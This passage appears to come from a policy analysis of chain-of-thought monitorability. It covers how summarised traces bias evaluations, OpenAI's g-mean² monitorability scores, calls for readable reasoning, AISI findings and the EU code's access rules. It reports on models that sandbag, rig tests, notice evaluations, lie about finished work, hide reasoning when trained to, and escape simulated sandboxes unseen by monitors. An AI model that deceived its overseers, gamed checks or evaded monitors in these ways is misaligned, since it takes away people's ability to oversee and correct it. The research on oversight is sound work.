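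An evaluator has to calculate the true rate by dividing the observed rate by both the share of motives that the model writes down and the share of those that the summary preserves. The evaluator rarely knows either share. Suppose it observes a rate of 14.4% in summaries, assumes the model writes down 90% of its motives, and thinks the summary preserves between 30% and 90% of those.

| Share of written motives the summary preserves | True rate that fits an observed 14.4% |
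|---|---|
| 90% | About 18% |
| 60% | About 27% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | About 53% |

The evaluator can therefore say only that the true rate is between about 18% and 53%. If it is also unsure of the share written and estimates it at 60% to 95%, the range widens to about 17% to 80%.

More runs with the same summariser would barely narrow the range from 18% to 53%, which comes from not knowing what the summariser removed. They would reduce the usual 95% margin of error around 14.4%, from about seven percentage points with 100 runs to about 0.7 with 10,000. A small sample of raw traces next to their summaries would help much more, because the evaluator could count how many motives each version contained.

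The formula also suggests that OpenAI could see more of Claude's written motives in the 2025 exchange than Anthropic could see of o3's and o4-mini's. If Anthropic summarised 5% of Claude's traces, and those summaries preserved 40% of written motives, OpenAI could see 97% of them. If long scenarios led Anthropic to summarise half the traces, OpenAI could still see 70%. Anthropic had at most summaries for o3 and o4-mini, so on the same assumption it could see at most 40% of their written motives.

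### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an evaluator never sees a bad motive where there is none, but real evaluators sometimes do, especially when they use a language model to search thousands of traces. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of runs with no bad motive. For the model with a true rate of 40%, the rate observed through summaries rises from 14.4% to 17.4%, a modest error. But if the true rate were 2%, the evaluator would flag about 5.6% of runs, and almost seven in eight of those flags would be false. Raw traces could raise the rate of false alarms because they contain more text to misread, some of it as garbled as o3's.

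The share of a model's reasoning that appears in its trace also varies. The Decoder reported that, in a 2025 Anthropic study, models obscured their actual thinking more often in tasks that didn't require detailed reasoning. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, METR raised the possibility that Opus 4 was doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.

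A summariser may also preserve some motives more often than others. If it is meant to keep the main steps of a solution, it might keep a plan to rig a test, since the plan is part of the solution, but drop a passing remark that the task looks like an evaluation. Evaluators reading the summaries would then see a large share of the cheating but a small share of the evaluation awareness, and a single estimate of the share visible would be wrong for both.

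The formula also doesn't apply well to actions. Outputs revealed almost all the covert actions in the September 2025 anti-scheming study, so hiding the traces would have barely changed the count. Apollo's ranking of Muse Spark as unusually test-aware is much more vulnerable to the problem.

### Open traces can also clear a model

In the formula, hiding text can only lower the observed rate, which is right when the evaluator is counting motives found in the text. But evaluators often use the trace to find out why a model did something that looks bad, and a missing trace can then make the model look worse than it is.

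In one of OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 played a security system that had to return an empty reply to anyone without the right password. An attacker told it to repeat its instructions. In its reasoning, Opus 4 identified the trick and decided to return the empty reply and keep the password secret. It then explained this decision to the attacker and quoted the password. The leak was a real security failure, but the reasoning shows that the model was trying to protect the password and blundered. A tester who saw only the leak might have thought the attack had persuaded the model.

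A second invented example shows how this affects a published rate. Evaluators test two models 100 times each, and each model's outputs contain 20 apparent offences. The evaluators then read the raw traces.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent offences in the outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Cases the traces show to be confusion | 8 | 2 |
| Deliberate offences found only in the traces | 3 | 10 |
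| Final count | 15 | 28 |

Reading the traces makes model C look better and model D look worse. An evaluator with only the outputs can't tell whether its count of 20 is too high or too low, so it can't correct for the missing traces with a standard penalty.

Traces can also reveal reasons to give a model less credit for good behaviour. OpenAI gave o3 a task in which a password check had to finish in under a millisecond, although the required method is deliberately slow. o3 worked out that this was impossible and considered cheating, but wrote that it must not cheat for ethical reasons and that the task was "likely a honeypot", meaning a trap. It decided to report the problem. Although o3 gave an ethical reason, its suspicion makes its honesty here weaker evidence of good character, as with the honest answers Apollo had seen from it.

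Confusion is probably more often the innocent explanation in tests with complicated instructions, where an honest mistake can look like sabotage. Hidden intent probably matters more in tests where the model can achieve its aim with an ordinary-looking answer, such as by deliberately getting questions wrong. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the test and the model.

### The incentive to show less

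The bias can go either way, but a developer has some reason to expect that sharing reasoning traces will hurt it. An evaluator who finds a plan to deceive can quote it in words that anyone can understand. That attracts far more attention than finding that a suspicious act was a mistake, which only removes one case from a table. This difference was part of Hobbhahn's worry about how the public would read o3's traces.

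In the first invented example, a developer that replaced raw traces with summaries would lower its model's observed rate from 36% to 14.4% without changing the model. To reach the same observed rate while still sharing raw traces, it would have to reduce the true rate from 40% to 16%, which could take months of research. Readers who compare only the published figures would give the developer equal credit in either case.

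Training the model to write less about its motives would have the same effect on the published figure. If the share of motives it wrote down fell from 90% to 36%, an evaluator with full access to the raw traces would also observe 14.4%. This is worse than a summary, because it hides the motives from the developer too. With a summary, the developer still has the raw text and can search it for warning signs.

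Nothing in the exchange shows that either company hid reasoning for this purpose. OpenAI had given other reasons for hiding its traces since 2024, and in this exchange it voluntarily published o3's plans to get questions wrong. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model was better aligned than its own Opus 4. Both companies evidently accepted some embarrassment, though each chose which excerpts to publish.

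An evaluator that has seen only summaries could weaken the incentive by publishing the range from 18% to 53% instead of the single figure of 14.4%. A developer whose true rate was 20% would then gain by giving the evaluator its traces, because the evaluator could replace the range with an estimate close to 20%. A developer whose true rate was 48% would gain little and would probably prefer the range.

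If evaluators did this consistently, readers could treat a developer's refusal to share its traces as evidence of a high true rate. The evidence would be weak, because a developer with a well-behaved model may still fear that a competitor will copy the model's reasoning. That fear is strongest when the evaluator is a competitor, as in this exchange.

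## OpenAI's comparison of monitorability across developers

Anyone who holds raw traces can measure how much they reveal. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this for four of the company's own models and three from other developers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they tested how accurately a second model, called the monitor, could predict something about a model's behaviour from what that model wrote. They built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total.

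The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons faithfully in French and the monitor can't read French, the trace is no use to that monitor.

### Three kinds of test

To grade a monitor, the researchers needed to know why a model had acted as it did. They couldn't observe this directly, so they found three workarounds.

| Type of test | What the testers do | What the monitor has to work out |
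|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the change | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with a hard-to-guess answer and only a few known routes to it | Whether the model took one of those routes |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result shows how the model behaved | Whether the model cheated, lied or attempted sabotage |

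In one intervention test, the model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether its author behaved badly. The testers add the user's opinion to see whether it sways the model's judgment. In one process test, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Physicists know three ways to solve this, all of which use special relativity, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them.

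The outcome-property tests include coding tasks that the researchers believe no honest program can pass. If a model's program passes, they conclude that the model cheated, which is wrong if it found a real solution. In the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged models that had attempted sabotage and failed, and the answer key wrongly counted those flags as false alarms. The researchers filtered out some of these cases as a temporary fix.

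### The score

Guan and colleagues score monitorability with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 16 of those 20 (a true positive rate of 0.8) and clears 72 of the 80 honest runs (a true negative rate of 0.9), so the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears an honest run.

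The researchers chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates. If the model cheated in only 20 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor would still score 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. But g-mean² does not show what share of flagged runs are false alarms. In this example, the monitor would flag 114 runs, and only 16 of them would contain cheating.

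Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model that picks a hinted answer might have picked it anyway. In the paper's example, a model without the hint guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers, although nobody can tell which ones. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of the runs with hinted answers gets a true positive rate of 1.

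This is lenient. In the example, the hint determined 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those cases and still receive a perfect score.

Process tests have no true negatives, because a model with a wrong answer may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error. The researchers set the true-negative rate to 1 and count only the true positives.

### What the traces added

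Guan and colleagues usually used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. They gave it the trace alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The monitor did significantly better with the trace alone than with only actions and answers, at every level of reasoning effort, and it generally did best with everything. They concluded that most models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" through their traces, but that monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor had only actions or a short trace.

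Longer traces usually gave higher scores, so the same model can look easy or hard to monitor depending on how long its user lets it reason. OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning for a long time could roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needs more computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Traces were less helpful for detecting some behaviours. Monitors were very bad at detecting when the user's opinion had swayed the model's judgement of the forum anecdotes. They also missed some lies in tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool or image was missing. These lies took little planning, since the model only had to claim that it had done the work. This fits METR's argument that traces are most informative when a model has to work something out in writing.

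Questioning a model is a weak substitute for access to its reasoning traces. The researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitorability improved when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, but much less when it saw only the reply.

### Which models OpenAI could rank

OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other developers' models, but there was some overlap. o3-mini offered the best combination of a high score and a short trace, followed by GPT-5. Below them, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were roughly level with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last, although it did relatively well when the monitor saw only actions and answers.

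For this comparison, the researchers ran only the tests that don't need tools. This excluded all the outcome-property tests, so no model in the ranking could rig a coding task, sabotage a codebase or falsify a log. Apart from a simple sandbagging test, the ranking mostly measures how well a monitor can tell that a hint or an opinion swayed a model, or which theorem the model used. The researchers found some correlation between different kinds of test, which suggests these results are relevant to misbehaviour, but a model that readily mentions a theorem might be much less open about sabotage.

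A bigger problem with the sample is that OpenAI chose only outside models that showed their full reasoning through an API, which excluded Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4 models. Anthropic said it summarised only the long traces of Claude 4 models, but long traces are usually the most monitorable.

Excluding these models was the right decision, since mixing raw traces with summaries can reverse a ranking. If a summary again preserves 40% of the evidence, the true positive rate of the monitor that scored 0.72 falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and its score falls to 0.29, barely better than a coin flip. METR found in a January 2026 study, whose figures it corrected that July, that access to raw traces raised monitors' average detection rate for GPT-5 from 52% to 80%. Summarised traces made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though METR says the two results are not directly comparable.

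But the exclusion left an odd set of competitors. Anthropic was already selling Claude Sonnet 4.5 when OpenAI published the ranking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in last place. The DeepSeek entry is a small model that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on reasoning from R1. The full R1 is far larger and its traces are also visible, so access alone doesn't explain why OpenAI used the small one. Readers can't tell from the ranking whether GPT-5 was easier to monitor than Gemini 3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably what most of them want to know.

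It is unclear whether this selection helped or hurt OpenAI. A small model may have to write down more of its reasoning, which would raise the DeepSeek model's score. But a developer that shows raw traces to customers has a reason to train its models to write presentable ones, a pressure OpenAI wanted to avoid when it hid o1's traces. If that training removes information a monitor needs, models with public traces will tend to score worse than models with hidden ones.

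The selection also gives developers another reason to hide traces. Anthropic came last with a model whose reasoning it had shown in full, while the ranking excluded its newer models because they returned summaries. Anthropic had switched to summaries months before the study appeared, so the change wasn't a response to the result. But a developer deciding whether to publish its traces could reasonably expect a competitor to use them in a similar comparison.

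### Who could check OpenAI's scores

Any researcher with the test materials could repeat the measurements on the other developers' three models. For OpenAI's four, they would also need raw traces that the company doesn't release. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that third parties can't reproduce a developer's scores without the traces. METR had received some of GPT-5's traces, and Apollo had received traces from o3 and o4-mini, so each could in principle have checked part of the ranking if OpenAI had agreed. Other researchers could test gpt-oss, but its score wouldn't confirm GPT-5's.

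Every monitor in the study was an OpenAI model, so an outside check would be valuable. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's scores may be inflated if its models and monitors share habits of language. Having Claude or Gemini read the same traces would test this, but OpenAI had asked METR not to do that. Researchers can still do part of the check by running a Claude monitor on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. If it scores well above a GPT-5 monitor of similar ability, the concern is justified.

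Another reason for outside checks is that training can suppress particular thoughts without changing the overall score much. The researchers trained two models of about o4-mini's size to hide their reasoning. They rewarded the first for making its later actions hard to predict from its trace. Its traces shrank, eventually to single filler words such as "Weasel", and its score dropped sharply. They penalised the second for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks but showed no general decline. The researchers suspect that the targeted topics rarely came up in training. An evaluator who saw only a developer's average score could easily miss such a change.

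### The April 2026 release

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for calculating g-mean² in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They hoped that other developers would begin reporting the monitorability of their own models. The release lets developers do this without sharing traces, because they can run the tests on their own servers and publish only the scores. These scores would be easier to compare across developers, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer that produced them.

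The release omits tests that rely on private or restricted data and includes only parts of some others. For example, it contains the impossible coding tasks based on LiveBench, a public benchmark, but not the one based on an OpenAI interview question. The accompanying software only simulates a test run with made-up outputs, so a developer has to connect its own model and monitor. OpenAI doesn't plan to support the software, but it published GPT-5.4's results on the released tests, so other developers have at least one model to compare with.

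The researchers also changed how they select questions for the intervention tests. They run each question 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, it will appear to have one about half the time by chance. The December study kept every question where an effect appeared, so some scores partly reflected noise. The new method uses 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score.

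This correction removed one worrying result. In the December study's sandbagging test, a model had appeared to become harder to monitor late in training because it had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little sandbagging to detect. OpenAI used the new method for the scores it added to its system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the December ranking.

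Researchers outside OpenAI have adopted the method. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used g-mean² to track two models during training, even before the release. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of the evaluations to 12 models to study whether models that can control what they write are also harder to monitor. The answer varied with the kind of control and the evaluation.

Davies and Bearman reviewed public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that the companies generally use different tasks, conditions and measures to assess monitorability. All three report how much access to the trace improves a monitor's performance. Google compares the same three views as OpenAI: trace, actions, and both together. Anthropic reports results on SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test from which OpenAI took 14 environments for its own suite. Davies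 and Bearman record no full set of scores on OpenAI's tests from either Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, but outsiders had no common score for comparing its monitorability with Claude's or Gemini's.

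## Joint calls to keep reasoning traces readable

In July 2025, the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned of the kind of decline that OpenAI later reported for Astra, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect the readability of their models' reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of its 41 authors. An industry group and several policy researchers have since made similar calls. Most of these calls do not ask developers to open their traces to outsiders.

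### Who signed the 2025 paper

Of the 41 authors, 25 worked for AI developers: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and the start-up Magic. Nine worked for external evaluators: six at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two at Apollo Research and one at METR. The other seven came from universities, research groups and the company Scale AI. Four other experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

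Everyone signed as an individual, so the paper committed no company to anything. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer was among the authors.

### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, so a late layer's result can't go back to an early one. To reuse that result in the early layers, the model has to write a token, which it then reads at the next step.

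In a simplified example, a model has 80 layers, each of which can do one step of reasoning. If a problem takes 300 steps, and each step depends on the one before, the model needs four passes through its layers. It therefore has to write something down at least three times along the way, and a monitor can read what it wrote.

The signatories use "externalised reasoning property" to mean that a Transformer must use its trace as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The first part follows from the Transformer's design, while the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and mostly still use words as people do. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, which helps monitors, but the signatories consider this tendency less reliable because a model could stop doing it.

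The joint paper argues that the trace has to contain some of the model's reasoning when a task is difficult, but it acknowledges that the incriminating part could be missing. It also leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Later research supports that caution. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring failed on tasks where the model needed its written reasoning. The experiments show that a model can depend on its trace even when the trace doesn't reveal what influenced it. They covered only harmless behaviour in models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss a frontier model's plan to sabotage something.

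### How developers could lose it

The paper describes four ways traces could become less useful. One is more reinforcement learning, because training that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary English. o3's odd vocabulary of "watchers" and "aggregators" may be an early sign of this drift.

Developers could also train the trace directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. OpenAI's experiments had already shown that this can teach a model to hide its intentions.

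Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its reasoning more pleasant too. Even METR's advice to find exploits with a monitor and then repair the scoring software carries some risk. Developers would fix only the exploits that models wrote about, so over several training runs they could end up favouring models that cheat without writing about it.

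The last danger is a new architecture. If the simplified model could run its 80 layers four times before writing anything, it would have 320 steps and could solve the whole problem without writing out its reasoning. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

### Three different requests

A developer can keep traces readable, publish readability scores, or let outsiders read the traces, and it can do any one of these without the others. OpenAI gave Apollo and AISI access to Astra's reasoning even though Astra's traces had become less informative. A developer could also keep its traces fully readable without sharing them with anyone.

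| Proposal | Keep traces readable | Publish scores | Let outsiders read traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, July 2025 | Weigh readability in training and release decisions | Yes, in system cards | No recommendation on showing them to users; no request for evaluator access |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Yes, "all else equal" | Yes, where appropriate | Declines to recommend public disclosure; no request for evaluator access |
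| Delaney and colleagues | Yes, through agreements or law if necessary | Yes, in system cards | Calls for ways to verify compliance |
| Redwood Research, September 2026 | Publish a policy on trading readability against performance | Yes, including for strong unreleased models | Outside experts would see unredacted test results and run their own experiments |
| Davies and Bearman, November 2026 | Encourage it through disclosure | Yes, on four measures | Yes, raw traces for qualified third parties |

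The 2025 signatories recommended that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might release an earlier checkpoint instead. The signatories would also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

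The paper discusses showing traces to users but not to other outsiders. Users who could read the reasoning might report problems, but the developer might then train the reasoning to "look safe" to avoid legal or reputational trouble. The signatories therefore wrote that "we don't make an explicit recommendation either way on this". Citing the paper in favour of public traces or against access for evaluators overreads it.

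The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, went slightly further in a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It asked developers to publish evaluations, to avoid training traces to "look nice", and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until other methods offer as much insight. It also asked them to treat monitorability as a key safety feature, perhaps by giving up changes that make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. It declined to recommend public disclosure, so that developers would not feel outside pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. But the Forum added that other considerations might override its arguments, so each developer can decide when they do.

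Two papers came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, focuses on getting developers to act together. It calls for governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance before any rule exists, and for outside researchers to work on controlling new architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

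Davies and Bearman make the clearest request for access. They started with 21 possible measures, scored each for qualities such as how informative and practical it was, and kept five. Access to raw traces, which they pair with access to details of the model's architecture, comes first because outsiders need it to check the other four. Those cover how easily a person can follow the trace, whether it reflects the model's real reasoning, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the trace helps the monitor. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported something on every measure, but none has reported all five.

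Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps that a model can carry out without writing anything readable. In the proposal's simplified example, looping the layers raises this depth from 80 to 320. Developers would report it for every general-purpose model, released or not, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator could check the figures by interviewing staff, without seeing the design itself. Staff would also have a way to report false figures.

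Redwood also wants stress tests in which researchers prompt or fine-tune a model to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor catching it. Outside experts would review the evidence about every six months. They could hardly do this without reading many raw traces, though Redwood doesn't explicitly request a standing right to read them.

### What has happened to readability since

In March 2026, OpenAI reported the fairly reassuring finding that models struggled to control their reasoning traces, and that they got worse at it with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. Six months later, Astra's greater control over its traces made that finding less reassuring.

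Astra's traces were also shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. News reports suggested that Astra had a looped architecture like the one in the example. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this and said it was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the decline. Outsiders would need something like Redwood's proposal, published a week after the system card, to check that statement.

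People who had signed the same paper disagreed about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's two lead authors, had by then moved from AISI to OpenAI, and The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" by the trend.

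The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. However, Google still described Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, and found that, after accounting for length, the model had no more control over its trace than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

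In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models with better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, could do more without a trace. Some changes in architecture had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

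The pretraining result poses the biggest problem for the joint calls. The dangers listed in the 2025 paper are mostly things a developer could choose not to do, such as training traces to look nice, but a developer can hardly stop improving pretraining, which is one of the main ways it makes better models. Measuring opaque serial depth would also miss the effect, since a better-trained model may do more reasoning with the same number of layers. One alternative in Redwood's proposal, comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, would help. In December the LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asked every leading developer to publish this kind of comparison, as OpenAI had done.

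AISI reached a similarly pessimistic view. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, universities and other organisations. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports more than 20 ways oversight could degrade and no agreement on whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected.

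In AISI's tests, recent models could solve harder problems without written reasoning and were better at leaving things out of a trace when told to. They also escaped weak simulated sandboxes more often without alerting a monitor that read only their actions. But the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and models had difficulty keeping content out of very long traces. According to Ifeng's Chinese-language news report on the study (2026), AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own.

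### What AISI could read

AISI's access to reasoning is clearest for Astra. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had found that the model's raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", so AISI must have seen raw text. In the table, "not stated" means that ifeng's account of the December study does not give the detail.

| Model | Developer | What is known about AISI's access to its reasoning |
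|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AISI read raw reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | The study includes a rate at which the model considered whether it was in a test, which implies some access to its reasoning; form not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | The study quotes a remark from its reasoning, but Apollo reported a very similar one, so AISI may not have found it; form not stated |
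| "DERWENT" | Not disclosed | Not stated |

AISI used the codename DERWENT for the newest model it tested and did not name its developer. DERWENT got past the monitor in the sandbox test less often than Mythos 5.2 but more often than earlier models. Anonymity may have been a condition of testing the model before release. It also spares the developer embarrassment, which weakens the reputational pressure that Davies and Bearman hope disclosure will create.

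During AISI's long simulated hacking exercises in the Astra tests, the ordinary interface failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it should have, according to the system card. A tester without privileged access would have had neither the raw trace nor a summary for much of that work.

AISI can't count on getting the models either. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give AISI its new models. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic evidently made at least one exception or changed its mind.

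### The coordination problem

A developer may have to give up speed or performance to keep traces readable, while much of the benefit goes to others. Delaney and colleagues call the developer's loss, relative to the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". They suggest that its size determines what kind of coordination is necessary.

In an invented example, two developers compete. Each one that keeps its traces readable loses 4 points by doing so, but both developers gain 3 points each because a serious accident becomes less likely.

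| | B keeps traces readable | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps traces readable** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by giving up readable traces, and the same is true for B. Both therefore give them up and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept them.

If the cost fell below 3, each developer would keep its traces readable out of self-interest, and publishing scores might be enough to keep them doing so. Between 3 and 6, both would benefit from an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. Above 6, both would be better off without an agreement, and a government that cared about the rest of the public would have to impose one.

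Nobody has measured well how much developers give up by keeping reasoning traces readable, but the Astra case suggests that it is enough to matter. OpenAI reported the decline in readability, faced criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to keep traces readable, which seems right.

Someone would also need to check that developers kept to an agreement. A developer that promised readable traces but secretly adopted latent reasoning would gain an advantage, and competitors couldn't detect the switch from summaries. Some developers might avoid latent reasoning only while they believe others are doing the same, and an unfounded rumour could then end their restraint. That is presumably why the reporting on Astra worried Pachocki. Outside evaluators with access to traces and architectures could correct such rumours,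 so access would help keep traces readable, even though most of the joint calls don't ask for it.

People at OpenAI are now publicly calling for coordination. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI, wrote that it was in "everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability". Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI has said it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in new situations. The wording quoted by The Stack doesn't specify the limit, so a competitor couldn't rely on it or tell whether OpenAI had crossed it.

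### Replies

Some researchers think developers may have to give up less than they fear to keep traces readable. Long traces are expensive, so developers have a reason to train models to reason more briefly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) suggests that they can sometimes do this without making traces much less faithful or much harder to monitor. But the experiments didn't cover long tasks with hidden objectives, where monitoring matters most, because the models were too weak to complete them reliably.

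Developers may also be able to restore readability after losing it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its own output. All three models tested had become less monitorable, one of them after training against a monitor, and all three improved. The method trains the trace, which the Forum wanted developers to avoid, but it uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular reader. A trace that predicts the answer could still omit the motive for it. If the method works on frontier models, though, readability could require only one more training stage.

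Another reply is that developers shouldn't commit to traces at all. The 2025 signatories themselves warned that firm commitments might rule out better safety methods, such as supervising how a model reasons. OpenAI has responded to Astra partly by stressing the need for ways to audit alignment beyond the trace. Such methods are a sensible backup, but AISI's May report found the alternatives too immature to make up for what monitors stand to lose.

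*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, makes the legal case for readable traces on grounds of accountability. It argues that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", meaning people's ability to examine what an AI system did and why. The article begins with the incidents of 2026, including a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers discovered only recently. Its position is stricter than the Forum's because it treats scrutability as a condition of progress, while the Forum would weigh it against other considerations.

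METR's reliance on raw traces in the Hugging Face investigation gives some support to the argument for keeping traces readable. If the agents had reasoned without writing their reasoning down, investigators would have had the logs of the attack but much less evidence of what the agents were trying to do. If OpenAI had refused access to the traces, their readability would have helped only OpenAI.

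## Proposals for uniform access to reasoning traces

So far, each developer has mostly decided for itself which evaluators may read its raw traces. The closest thing to a common rule is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Policy researchers, evaluators and OpenAI have since proposed other arrangements.

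### What the EU code requires

The code's rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

The code normally requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test its model before release. The developer must give them "adequate access to the model", including chains of thought and activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) "as appropriate", so access to reasoning traces isn't guaranteed. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer might argue that an evaluator can test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons from its answers alone. It would struggle to argue this about sandbagging, because the code also requires developers to minimise the risk that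 a model deceives its testers.

The rule is stronger after release. Developers must then give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, including each version's chains of thought, "if available". A developer is exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe under the code.

The code's glossary doesn't define "chains-of-thought", so a developer might try to offer summaries instead. But the code elsewhere gives "hidden chains-of-thought" as an example of something outsiders can't see, which suggests the drafters meant the raw text. "If available" is also vague. A developer that shows customers a summary must have the raw trace, but it could argue that it doesn't make the trace available to anyone.

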